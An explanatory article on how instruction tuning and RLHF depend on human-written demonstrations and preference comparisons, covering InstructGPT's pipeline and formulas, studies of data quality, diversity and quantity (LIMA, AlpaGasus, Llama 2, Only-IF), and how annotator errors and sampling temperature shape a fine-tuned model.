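# How instruction tuning and RLHF depend on human-written data and human feedback

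## Where people enter instruction tuning and RLHF

Instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) are two methods for turning a language model that continues text into one that carries out requests. Instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), trains the model to imitate written answers to instructions. RLHF trains it to produce answers that score highly with a second model, which is trained on people's judgements. RLHF became widely known with the release of ChatGPT, and developers still use both methods, usually one after the other and alongside newer ones. People write the answers that the model imitates in instruction tuning, and they compare the model's own answers to provide the judgements for RLHF. It is still unclear how much a finished model's behaviour depends on the quality of this human work, and how much of the work other models and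 automatic checks can take over.

### What a pretrained model does with an instruction

Developers first pretrain a language model on a very large body of text, mostly from the internet, adjusting the model until it predicts well which token (a word or part of a word) comes next. Pretraining treats a request like any other text. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) announced InstructGPT, a version of the company's GPT-3 model with instruction tuning and RLHF added, and compared the two models' responses to the prompt "Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old in a few sentences". GPT-3 returned a list of further prompts to explain gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution to a 6 year old. InstructGPT's answer began "People went to the moon".

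GPT-3's list is a reasonable prediction, since a line like that on a web page could easily belong to a set of exercises, with more below it. The problem is the training objective. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper that describes InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues point out that predicting the next token of a web page is a different goal from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, made the same point in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022).

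Larger pretrained models still behave this way. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B, a pretrained model more than twice the size of GPT-3. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model continued with George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida, an executive order, plant breeders' rights and a note on the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a model that had undergone RLHF and other further training, named Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped.

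Even without further training, GPT-3 could often do the task if the user knew how to ask. Ouyang and colleagues put a prefix with a few examples before each instruction, and two of them each spent an hour looking for the best prefix. Annotators preferred the largest InstructGPT's answers to plain GPT-3's 85% of the time, and to those of GPT-3 with the prefix 71% of the time. So a careful prompt can get part of the effect of further training by changing how the model responds by default, but clearly not all of it.

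### The pipeline, step by step

InstructGPT had forerunners, mainly in work on summarising text, but its recipe became the standard one. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI, and selected them with a screening test. The usual word for people who do this paid work of writing answers or judging a model's answers is annotators. Their work and the prompts of OpenAI's customers went into three training sets, whose sizes Ouyang and colleagues give in numbers of prompts:

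| Training set | Prompts from annotators | Prompts from customers | Total | What annotators added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 11,295 | 1,430 | 12,725 | A written answer |
| Comparisons | 6,623 | 26,584 | 33,207 | A ranking of 4 to 9 model answers |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 | 31,144 | Nothing |

People also wrote the prompts. Customers seldom sent plain instructions to GPT-3, so the annotators had to write the first ones. They made up some freely, aiming for variety. For others, they combined an instruction with several example queries and responses, or followed uses that customers had named when they applied for access. OpenAI trained a first InstructGPT on this material, released it as a beta in early 2021, and then collected the prompts customers typed into its test page. It took no more than about 200 prompts from any one customer and filtered personal information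 out of the training prompts. The moon prompt could have come from either an annotator or a customer.

Next, an annotator writes an answer. For the moon prompt it might run: "Some astronauts flew to the moon in a rocket. They walked around, picked up rocks and flew home." A prompt together with such an answer is a demonstration. Instruction tuning adjusts the pretrained model so that the written answer becomes more probable, by minimising the cross-entropy loss on the answer's tokens:

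$$L(\phi) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\phi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the annotator's answer, $T$ is the number of tokens in that answer, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ is all the answer's tokens before it. The model is $\pi_\phi$, with adjustable parameters $\phi$, and $\pi_\phi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability it gives to the token the annotator wrote. If the model gives the opening word "Some" a probability of 0.01, that token adds 4.6 to the loss; at a probability of 0.5, it adds 0.7. Lambert explains that this is the same loss as in pretraining, except that it leaves out the prompt's tokens, so the model learns to produce answers rather than questions.

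The model is trained to reproduce the annotator's text, including any mistakes, and gets no credit for a different answer that is equally good. InstructGPT's demonstrations were short, averaging 38 tokens for the annotators' own prompts and 88 for customers' prompts. People also wrote less separate material than the total of 12,725 suggests, because OpenAI built several training examples from one instruction by drawing different sets of its example queries and responses.

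People can usually recognise a good answer faster than they can write one, so RLHF collects comparisons. The instruction-tuned model generates several answers to the same prompt and an annotator ranks them. For example, the model might give four answers to the moon prompt. Answer A explains the landing in two plain sentences. Answer B is accurate but full of technical terms like "lunar module" and "orbital rendezvous". Answer C is simple and lively, but says the astronauts met people who live on the moon. Answer D is another list of prompts. Most annotators would put A at the top and D at the bottom. The order of B and C depends on what the annotators' instructions tell them to value. While OpenAI was collecting training data, it told annotators to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluations it told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first,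 which could well change the order of B and C.

Each ranking breaks down into preference comparisons, judgements that one of two answers to the same prompt is better. A ranking of four answers gives six pairs and a ranking of nine gives 36, so OpenAI had roughly ten times as many comparisons as prompts.

A reward model condenses these comparisons into a score. OpenAI took an instruction-tuned model of 6 billion parameters, removed the layer that produces next-token probabilities, and trained the rest to produce a single number for a prompt and answer. What connects scores to choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons:

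$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r_\theta(x,y_1)}}{e^{r_\theta(x,y_1)} + e^{r_\theta(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_1) - r_\theta(x,y_2)\big)$$

The reward model, with parameters $\theta$, gives an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ the score $r_\theta(x,y)$. The predicted probability that a person prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ is $\sigma(r_\theta(x,y_1) - r_\theta(x,y_2))$, where the logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ converts any number $z$ into a probability. If answer A scores 1.5 and answer B scores 0.5, the predicted chance that a person picks A is 73%. Training minimises the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the annotators' choices. With those two scores, a vote for A adds 0.31 to the loss and a vote for B adds 1.31, so repeated votes for B would soon raise B's score relative to A's. OpenAI averaged the loss over all the pairs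 from one prompt.

The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so the scale has no natural zero. OpenAI set one by shifting the scores until the annotators' own demonstrations averaged 0. Lambert describes the Bradley-Terry form as a useful approximation. It assumes that every answer has a single underlying strength and that disagreement between people is noise around it. When two groups want different things from an answer, a single score has to average their preferences.

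Reinforcement learning comes last. The model, now called the policy, writes an answer to a prompt, receives one score for the whole of it, and shifts towards answers that score well. OpenAI did this with an algorithm named proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The quantity to maximise is:

$$J(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi_\phi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\, r_\theta(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y \mid x)} \,\right]$$

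$D$ is the set of prompts, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over prompts $x$ from $D$ and the answers $y$ that the policy $\pi_\phi$ generates for them. The reward model gives each answer the score $r_\theta(x,y)$. $\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}$ is the instruction-tuned model from which reinforcement learning started, and it stays fixed. $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from it. Suppose an answer to the moon prompt scores 1.5, and the policy is now 20 times as likely to generate it as the starting model was. The natural logarithm of 20 is 3.0, so with $\beta$ at 0.1 the penalty is 0.3, which reduces the score to 1.2. The average of the logarithm of this probability ratio over the policy's answers is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

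The penalty guards against overoptimisation, which means raising the reward model's score past the point where the answers stop improving. Ouyang and colleagues also found that RLHF lowered the model's results on some public tests of reading comprehension and translation. To limit this decline, they added a term to the objective that also trains the policy to predict ordinary pretraining text.

Annotators take no part in this last step. Customers supply the prompts, and the annotators' judgement influences it only through the reward model. Developers can then repeat the process with new comparisons between the new policy's answers, although most of InstructGPT's comparisons used answers from the instruction-tuned models. Pipelines have since changed considerably. According to Lambert, Tülu 3 used about a million instruction examples, most of them written by models, and about a million preference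 pairs, and its training ended with reinforcement learning on tasks that can be checked automatically.

### A small model preferred to a large one

In the best-known result of the InstructGPT work, annotators preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The two have the same architecture, so the difference comes from the training on human data. That training took far less compute than pretraining. For the largest model, instruction tuning took 4.9 petaflop/s-days (a petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion operations a second for a day) and RLHF took 60, compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3.

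The team whose rankings had trained InstructGPT also did most of the judging, which could have biased the results in its favour. Ouyang and colleagues therefore hired a separate group who had produced no training data, and this group preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. Results were also similar on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3 rather than InstructGPT. But this preference does not mean that the small model was more factually accurate. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common human falsehoods, the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size, while the larger InstructGPT models did better than their GPT-3 counterparts.

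### Four parts of quality

Lambert lists high-quality data among the few principles of instruction tuning that have lasted. "Quality" covers at least four properties, and a dataset can have some of them without the others.

The obvious requirement is correctness. A demonstration, or the winning answer in a comparison, should be true and do what the prompt asks. OpenAI's guidelines for evaluators classed an answer as untruthful if it invented details in a summary or hedged about a false premise instead of refuting it.

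Coverage is the range of tasks in the data. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on two public collections, FLAN and T0, made up of existing language-processing datasets with instructions added. They used about a million examples from each, roughly 80 times the number of their own demonstrations. Both models performed slightly worse than the one trained only on the demonstrations, and annotators preferred full InstructGPT to the FLAN model in 78% of direct comparisons and to the T0 model in 79%. The public collections lean towards tasks that a computer can score, such as classification and question answering. These tasks made up only about 18% of customer requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

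Consistency means judging an answer by the same standard no matter who judges it or when. OpenAI's annotators agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and the instructions they were given changed during the project.

The fourth part is fit with what users want, and it can fail even where the other three hold. Asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that nobody could accurately predict this and went through the factors involved, although the pumpkin would most likely be blown to pieces. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that their own instructions caused this. They had told annotators to reward epistemic humility, so the annotators may have favoured answers that hedged, and the reward model may have learned to do the same. Annotators can follow such a guideline carefully and agree fully with one another, yet still train the model to give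 answers that users find useless. They are also seldom the people who wrote the prompts, so they have to guess from the text what the writer wanted, and they do not see where the answer will appear.

### The bottleneck claim

People who call human input the bottleneck of these methods claim that a model will be only as correct, broad, consistent and well fitted to its users as the demonstrations and comparisons allow, and that good demonstrations and comparisons are scarce.

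The formulas give some support to the claim about limits. Instruction tuning trains the model only towards the annotator's text, and RLHF trains it only towards a higher score from the reward model, apart from the terms that hold the policy near its starting point. Nothing in the training pushes directly towards a behaviour that annotators never showed or favoured. The observed failures fit this account. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT offered several theories. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that the training data had too few prompts with false premises, but they did not test this by adding such prompts and retraining. The comparison with FLAN and T0 is firmer evidence because the pretrained model stayed the same while the data changed, though everything about the data changed at once.

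Human input seems to largely determine which of its abilities from pretraining a model uses, and errors and gaps in that input affect the selection. But the input does not strictly limit the model to what people demonstrated. More than 96% of InstructGPT's training data was in English, yet the model could follow instructions in French and answer questions about code, though not always reliably. Annotators also preferred the models trained with RLHF to those that had only imitated demonstrations, so the annotators' own writing did not set an upper limit on the models' quality.

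At InstructGPT's scale, forty people produced enough data, and the data and computing together cost a fraction of what GPT-3 had. Sound judgement on every kind of task was harder to get. To save money, most comparisons were judged by only one annotator each, so OpenAI could not tell which ones a second person would have disputed. Annotators generally skipped evaluations that required expertise they lacked, and sometimes used a translation service for simple instructions in foreign languages. Ouyang and colleagues call it prohibitively expensive to have people supervise a model on every task it performs.

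Each claim matters only if the other is also true. If input limited the result but were plentiful, developers could buy more of it, and if it were scarce but made little difference, the shortage would not be a problem. Data written by models is meant to reduce the scarcity, but the input still limits the result, because a model's answers can also be wrong, narrow, inconsistent or unwanted.

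## What makes a good instruction dataset

InstructGPT's demonstrations worked better than much larger public collections, but the two kinds of data differed in tasks, answers and wording. To find out which difference matters, researchers change one property of a dataset at a time, most often the number of examples, the choice of instructions or the quality of the answers. The first results, in 2023, suggested that the number of examples hardly matters, but later work has shown that it does for some tasks, mainly those that need reasoning.

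### A thousand examples

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Meta's pretrained 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 demonstrations, without RLHF. They took 400 from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, 200 from wikiHow, 150 from a Reddit forum for creative writing and 50 from an academic collection of language tasks, and wrote the other 200 themselves. They wanted varied instructions but answers in a single style, that of a helpful assistant. They therefore kept only Stack Exchange answers that were well rated, between 1,200 and 4,096 characters long, and not written in the first person. They picked the Reddit examples by hand, because Reddit users often give the most votes to jokes.

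Crowd workers then compared LIMA's answers to 300 new prompts with those of other systems. They judged LIMA's answer equal or better in 43% of cases against GPT-4, 58% against Google's Bard and 65% against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. They also tended to prefer LIMA to the same LLaMA model fine-tuned on Alpaca, a Stanford dataset of 52,000 examples whose answers came from an OpenAI model.

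"Equal or better" includes ties, so GPT-4 still won more than half of the comparisons. Zhou and colleagues also acknowledge that LIMA was less dependable than a commercial product. Its training set had only 13 examples of how to handle harmful requests, and it responded safely to 6 of 10 test prompts with malicious intent.

LIMA's thousand examples contain about as much human-written text as InstructGPT's 12,725 demonstrations, because LIMA's answers are longer. Its wikiHow answers average 1,811 tokens each, and all its answers together come to nearly 700,000 tokens. InstructGPT's demonstrations come to about 555,000 tokens, based on the average lengths OpenAI reported. The comparison is rough because the two models split text into tokens differently.

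### Separating quality from quantity

To see why so few examples were enough, Zhou and colleagues trained a smaller, 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on datasets that differed mainly in one respect. ChatGPT graded the resulting models' answers for helpfulness from 1 to 6. Filtering for quality and style raised the average grade by half a point when the models were trained on 2,000 Stack Exchange examples. Training on 2,000 good answers to Stack Exchange's varied questions produced a better model than training on the same number from wikiHow, where every question begins with "How to". Making the filtered Stack Exchange set up to 16 times larger did not improve the results.

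The plateau is weaker evidence than it looks. All the added examples came from one site, so the larger sets may have contained little new for a model to learn. Also, ChatGPT, the grader, was told to reserve the top grade for answers that used headings, bullet points or numbered lists. Once a model had learned to format its answers this way, its grades could easily have stopped rising even if the content was still improving.

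Chen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpaGasus*, filtered the Alpaca dataset, many of whose answers were wrong or irrelevant. They had ChatGPT rate the accuracy of every answer from 0 to 5 and kept the 9,229 of 52,002 examples that scored at least 4.5. LLaMA models trained on this subset beat models trained on all of Alpaca on four test sets, with GPT-4 as the judge. Three people also compared the 13-billion-parameter versions on 160 prompts. By majority vote, the model trained on the subset won 63 comparisons, lost 33 and tied 64.

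To check whether the filtered subset did better merely because the training run was shorter, Chen and colleagues also trained a model on 9,000 examples drawn at random from Alpaca. It did clearly worse than the model trained on the filtered examples, so the selection made the difference. Models also improved steadily as the number of filtered examples rose from 3,000 to 6,000 to 9,000, and about 6,000 were enough to match the full dataset.

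The filter had drawbacks. It removed 82% of all examples but 88% of those about programming, leaving only 85 of 718, and the filtered 7-billion-parameter model showed no advantage in coding. The models trained on all 52,000 examples also scored about two points higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge across many subjects. ChatGPT had scored each example separately, so nothing in the procedure ensured that the filtered set stayed varied.

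Bukharin, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Data Diversity Matters for Robust Instruction Tuning*, built that protection in. To measure how well a subset $A$ represents the full dataset $V$, they used the facility location function:

$$d(A) = \sum_{v \in V} \max_{a \in A} \mathrm{sim}(a, v)$$

For every instruction $v$ in the full dataset, the function finds the most similar instruction $a$ in the subset and adds up these similarities. For example, a dataset might contain two nearly identical requests for sorting code, with a similarity of 0.9, and a request for a poem, with a similarity of 0.1 to each. A subset with both coding requests would score 1 + 1 + 0.1 = 2.1, and a subset with one coding request and the poem would score 1 + 0.9 + 1 = 2.9. Bukharin and colleagues built their subsets by repeatedly adding the example that most increased a weighted sum of this score and a quality score.

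One study compared models trained on different subsets of 3,000 Alpaca examples, scoring them on a scale where 1 means parity with a model trained on all 52,000. Choosing examples by ChatGPT's accuracy ratings alone scored 0.92, no better than the 0.93 for a random draw, while choosing for both quality and variety scored 1.03. On larger collections, choosing for quality alone beat random choice on average. In two of five datasets, however, it did worse than random choice on the hardest tenth of prompts. These results conflict less with AlpaGasus than they seem to, because AlpaGasus kept 9,000 examples, and a stricter filter that keeps only 3,000 narrows the range of tasks more.

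### Why Meta stopped at 27,540

Meta's experience with its Llama 2 chat models popularised the case for small datasets in industry. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that the company started with public instruction data but found much of it too uniform and too low in quality for dialogue. Meta set aside millions of these examples in favour of a smaller set commissioned from vendors, and the results improved notably. It stopped collecting at 27,540 demonstrations. Data from different vendors led to markedly different models, so paying for human writing did not guarantee good writing.

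Meta moved its annotation effort to preference comparisons partly because of a check of 180 examples, in which it compared the annotators' answers with those of the model it had just fine-tuned. The model's answers were often as good, and a model gains little from imitating annotators once it can write about as well as they do. Meta collected more than 1.4 million comparisons, and its reward models were still becoming more accurate with more of them when the paper came out.

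Meta stopped at 27,540 demonstrations because it judged that annotators' additional time was better spent comparing responses than writing more demonstrations. The number is not a measured limit on how many demonstrations are useful. A company with better writers, or with harder tasks for them, could have stopped at a different number.

### Choosing the instructions

Variety in the instructions matters because users will ask for things that no annotator thought of. In *Only-IF*, Zhang, Wang and Charton (2024) studied this with a task simple enough to control completely. They gave a small language model a string of letters and a replacement rule, such as "iss becomes art", which turns "mississippi" into "martissippi". They kept the training set at a million examples, varied the number of different rules in it, and tested the model on rules it hadn't been trained on.

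The model failed on new rules when it was trained on fewer than 300, even though it had seen thousands of examples of each. When trained on more than 1,000, it succeeded despite having far fewer examples per rule. The rules also had to differ in kind. When all of them used one restricted pattern, such as strings of repeated letters, a model trained on 500 or fewer never managed less restricted rules. These thresholds can't be assumed to hold for a chatbot, since the model was tiny and the task artificial. But the experiment separates the effect of variety from that of quantity, which is rarely possible with real datasets.

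Zhang and colleagues then tried the idea on real tasks. They fine-tuned DeepSeek-Coder, a programming model, on 20,000 programming examples, and it averaged 64.2 on standard coding tests. Replacing 2,000 of those examples with general instructions from Alpaca raised the average to 67.1, slightly above the 66.4 from training on 75,000 programming examples alone. Replacing 5,000 brought the average down to 64.5, so adding more variety stopped helping quite soon.

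Their results for a general-purpose model, Mistral 7B, look more dramatic, but mostly because of one test, which measures whether the model follows precise instructions. The model's average over many tests was 39.1 after training on 20,000 problems in mathematics, coding and logic, and 44.9 when broader instructions replaced half of those problems. Quadrupling the original problems to 80,000 raised the average only to 41.7. With the broader data, the score on the instruction-following test rose from 25.3 to 43.9, while the average on everything else rose from 47.3 to 49.0.

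If variety matters most, a developer might have a model write the instructions. *Building Instruction-Tuning Datasets from Human-Written Instructions with Open-Weight Large Language Models* (Ma, Mizuki and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such instructions are as good as those people write. The researchers took about 450,000 opening messages from real conversations between people and chatbots and replaced the original replies with answers from newer models. For comparison, they used Magpie, a family of datasets in which models wrote both the instructions and the answers. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on each dataset, and GPT-4 graded the resulting models' answers from 1 to 10 on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part conversations.

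| Who wrote the instructions | Model that wrote the answers | Examples | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model (Magpie) | Llama 3.1 405B | 49,052 | 5.61 |
| People | Llama 3.1 405B | 49,052 | 6.20 |
| People | Llama 3.1 405B | 300,000 | 6.54 |
| People | Llama 3.1 405B | 453,055 | 6.82 |
| Model (Magpie) | Gemma 2 27B | 200,000 | 5.82 |
| People | Gemma 2 27B | 200,000 | 6.50 |
| People | Gemma 2 27B | 453,671 | 6.40 |

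Human-written instructions added 0.59 points in one case and 0.68 in the other, with the answering model and the number of examples held fixed. Ma and colleagues attribute the gap entirely to the instructions, which may be slightly too strong. They followed Magpie's filtering method, but they reduced their own sets by keeping the examples whose answers a model had scored highest, so the gap could partly reflect how many examples they had to choose from. The advantage also did not hold for every model. OLMo 2 13B did better overall with a Magpie set with longer conversations, though it still answered the first message better after training on human-written instructions.

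The quality of the answers mattered even more. When Ma and colleagues kept the original chatbot replies from 2023, choosing the best one where there were several, the model scored 4.15. Replacing these with new answers from Llama 3.1 405B raised the score by more than 2.5 points, about four times the gain from having people write the instructions. In this experiment, people's most valuable contribution was their questions, because a model could write the answers.

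It is less certain why people's questions should be better. They come from users who wanted something, so they probably cover more of what other users will want. That would fit OpenAI's experience with InstructGPT, where annotators and customers supplied more open-ended requests than the public datasets contained.

### Style, ability and knowledge

Zhou and colleagues explained LIMA's success with the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, which became more influential than the model itself. According to this hypothesis, a model learns almost all of its knowledge and abilities during pretraining, while further training teaches it which format to use with users. If so, a small set of examples should be enough, because a format is easy to learn.

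Some of their smaller experiments fit this well. LIMA at first struggled with prompts that dictated the structure of an answer, such as a summary in bullet points. Adding six examples with various structures fixed much of this, and the model could then write a marketing plan with specified sections, though none of its training examples was one. LIMA's training data also initially had no conversations of more than one turn. Adding 30 raised the share of excellent replies in test conversations from 45% to 76%, and 30 are almost certainly too few to have taught the model to converse from scratch.

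Ma and colleagues found something similar in Japanese. They translated their English instructions into Japanese, had models answer them, and fine-tuned several models on the instructions and answers. The fine-tuned models learned to follow instructions in Japanese but still noticeably lacked knowledge specific to Japanese culture.

The hypothesis holds up much less well for reasoning. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) compared a version of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 fine-tuned on LIMA's 1,000 general examples with versions fine-tuned on 1,000 examples of a specific task, either school mathematics from the GSM8K dataset or questions that need several steps of inference. The task-specific models did far better on those tasks. As the datasets grew, style stopped improving after about 100 examples, but reasoning kept improving along a power law, so each doubling of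 the data still brought a gain. The paper also found that suitable fine-tuning helped models use new knowledge, which goes against the claim that pretraining supplies nearly all of a model's knowledge.

Part of the disagreement comes from how models are evaluated. Crowd workers who choose the nicer of two answers mostly notice tone, layout and completeness, which a model learns first, whereas mathematics tests are scored on the final answer. LIMA could therefore look close to the best models in crowd workers' comparisons and still have much to improve on mathematics tests.

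The hypothesis also conflates two claims, that a model's abilities come from pretraining and that a few examples are enough to bring them out. The results on reasoning refute the second claim for mathematics and multi-step questions. They are weaker evidence against the first, because a thousand worked problems may only make a model more reliable at arithmetic that was already in its pretraining data. None of these experiments distinguishes learning a new skill from learning to use an existing one consistently.

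More recent work on selecting data shows the same dependence on the task. In *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?*, Han and Huang (2026) used five methods to select the best tenth of each of two datasets, then compared models trained on those subsets with models trained on all the data. The models trained on the subsets did better in direct comparisons and on most tests. In school mathematics, training on all the data helped only with WizardLM, a dataset whose makers had rewritten simple instructions into harder ones with several steps. Llama 3.1 8B scored 55.4 on GSM8K after training on all of WizardLM and at most 52.8 after training on a tenth of it. Mistral 7B scored 32.4 and 29.4 respectively. With the other dataset, a version of Alpaca with answers from GPT-4, Llama scored almost 8 points higher after training on the best tenth than after training on the whole.

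Ma and colleagues' table supports the same conclusion about additional examples in general. With answers from Llama 3.1 405B, increasing the dataset from 49,052 examples to 453,055 raised the score by 0.62, even though the smaller set held the best-scored answers. With answers from Gemma 2, increasing it from 200,000 to 453,671 barely changed the score. So a dataset of hundreds of thousands of examples can still be too small, depending on what the next examples contain.

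Developers can also leave much of the training in reasoning to a later stage. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) found that a minimal set of demonstrations was enough to teach a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model the form of an answer, and that its reasoning then improved during reinforcement learning. The argument that a thousand examples are enough for instruction tuning holds in this case because reinforcement learning develops the reasoning afterward. The paper suggests that larger models may need even fewer demonstrations, but this is still a guess.

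### What a quality score measures

All these filters need a way to score a single example, and the scores in use measure quite different things. ChatGPT's ratings in AlpaGasus aim at accuracy. Other methods prefer examples that the model finds difficult, on the theory that it has more to learn from them. One such measure starts from perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 4 means that the model is about as unsure of each token as if it were choosing among four equally likely ones. The difficulty of an answer $y$ to an instruction $x$ is then

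$$\mathrm{IFD}(y \mid x) = \frac{\mathrm{PPL}(y \mid x)}{\mathrm{PPL}(y)}$$

where $\mathrm{PPL}(y)$ is the answer's perplexity on its own and $\mathrm{PPL}(y \mid x)$ its perplexity after the instruction. If the instruction lowers the perplexity from 8 to 4, the difficulty is 0.5. A value near 1 means that the instruction hardly helped the model predict the answer.

Han and Huang tested whether difficult examples help a model with related tasks. They placed each example in the prompt and measured how much it lowered the difficulty of those tasks. The tenth of examples that lowered it most shared 10% of its members with the most difficult tenth in one dataset and 14% in the other, when chance alone would give 10%. An example can be difficult because it requires careful reasoning, or because its answer is garbled or has little to do with the question.

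Necula, Gvadzabia and Serrano (2026), in *"High-Quality" Data for Early-Stage Instruction Tuning*, compared four simple measures under equal conditions:

- length, the number of tokens in the whole example
- response ratio, the number of tokens in the answer divided by the number in the prompt
- semantic density, a score for how rare the answer's words are on average
- alignment, the similarity in meaning between prompt and answer, as a separate language model calculates it

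For each measure, they sorted a dataset, split it into low, middle and high parts with about the same number of tokens, and trained a separate model on each part. They did this with two models (Qwen3.5 9B and Llama 3.1 8B) and two datasets (Natural Instructions and FLAN), for a total of 48 training runs. They judged each run by its perplexity on held-out examples and by Claude Sonnet 5's grades on 100 answers.

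Response ratio predicted the results best. The examples with high response ratios gave the clearest advantage in perplexity, consistently across models and datasets. Alignment looked useful on Natural Instructions, but on FLAN the examples with medium alignment did better than those with high alignment. The medium-alignment group held 49% of the examples with the highest response ratios, and it lost its advantage when Necula and colleagues removed them. Removing the best-aligned examples hardly changed the results for response ratio.

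Even examples with a high ratio often had short answers. The median answer in the high-ratio part of Natural Instructions was 9 tokens, compared with 1 in the rest. In FLAN the medians were 24.5 and 3. The ratio largely separates tasks where the model writes text from tasks where it chooses an answer. Many low-ratio tasks required one word, such as labelling a restaurant review positive or negative, while high-ratio tasks had the model write the review. Since a model learns mainly from predicting the answer, an example with a long passage and a one-word label uses most of its tokens on text from which the model learns little.

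Necula and colleagues ran each configuration with a single random seed, so they could not measure how much the results vary by chance. They used a tenth of each dataset, looked only at the early stage of training and tested only models with 8 to 9 billion parameters. Claude's grades leaned towards the high-ratio parts, but their margins of error overlapped heavily, so the result rests mostly on perplexity, which is an uncertain guide to the quality of answers. When Zhou and colleagues trained LIMA, perplexity on held-out text got worse while ChatGPT's grades for the model's answers got better.

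LIMA's data also shows why the ratio shouldn't be used as a filter by itself. Its wikiHow examples averaged 12 tokens per prompt and 1,811 per answer, a ratio of about 150, compared with between 4 and 5 for Stack Exchange. Yet the model trained on wikiHow did worse than the one trained on Stack Exchange, most likely because wikiHow's instructions were so alike. The ratio also doesn't measure accuracy, so a fluent answer full of errors scores the same as a correct one of the same length, even though errors in demonstrations can do harm of their own. Necula and colleagues themselves warn against using any single measure as a universal filter, since short answers can be correct and useful.

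In their study, "quality" means only how much a model gains from a given number of training tokens, and a count of tokens predicted that gain better than a comparison of meanings did. A dataset can be high in quality in this sense and still be inaccurate or too narrow for its users. A developer's claim to have trained on high-quality data therefore means little until the developer says what it measured.

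## What a model learns from poor demonstrations

Suppose 100 annotators each answer the question "What is 15% of 80?" Eighty write 12, the correct answer. The other twenty split evenly among four wrong answers: 1.2, 15, 65 and 120. A developer then fine-tunes a model on all 100 answers.

Suppose annotators answer a question correctly 80% of the time and make each of four mistakes 5% of the time, and that each answer is one token. The loss is lowest, at an average of 0.78, when the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.80 and each mistake 0.05. A model that gave the right answer a probability of 0.99 and divided the rest equally among the mistakes would have a loss of 1.21, so further instruction tuning would lower its accuracy towards the annotators' 80%.

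Users may still never see the mistakes, because the developer also sets the temperature, $\tau$, which controls how the model picks from its probabilities. The model raises each probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. At a temperature of 1, it is wrong one time in five, like the annotators. At 0.5, it gives the correct answer, 12, 98.5% of the time. Close to 0, it always chooses the most likely answer, so the mistakes disappear.

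A low temperature makes a model wrong more often when most annotators share a mistake. Suppose a coat costs $100, and the price rises by 10% and then falls by 10%. The coat now costs $99, but many people would say $100. If 55 of 100 annotators write $100 and 45 write $99, the model is wrong 55% of the time at a temperature of 1, 60% at 0.5 and always near 0. At a temperature near 0, the model gives the wrong answer if any single mistake is more common than the right answer. If 60 annotators were wrong but their answers were spread evenly over twelve mistakes, the model would still be right, because 40 annotators would have given the right answer and only five would have made each mistake.

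Real answers are many tokens long, and annotators word the same answer differently, so picking the most likely token at each step is only roughly like taking a vote among them.

### Outplaying the players

A model that removes scattered mistakes can do better than anyone it learned from. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) showed this with chess in *Transcendence*. They trained small language models on text records of moves and results from games on the website Lichess, without giving them the rules. Each model learned only from players rated up to 1000, 1300 or 1500, then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500, but the model trained on players rated up to 1500 did no better than the best of them.

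The improvement came mostly from a small number of positions. For the model trained on the weakest players, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. A weak player may play sensibly for most of a game and then blunder. If other weak players blunder in different positions, the most likely move in each position is usually a decent one.

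Zhang and colleagues think the third model failed because stronger players vary less in their moves. In positions common enough to measure, the variety of moves fell as the rating limit rose. Players rated 1500 presumably share more of their mistakes with each other than weaker players do, and a vote can't remove shared mistakes.

The paper also proves when such an improvement is possible, assuming that data is unlimited and every person is equally likely to respond to every input. At a temperature of 1, the model's behaviour is the average of everyone's, which can't be better than the best person's. At a low enough temperature, the model beats the best person if and only if always choosing the most likely response would.

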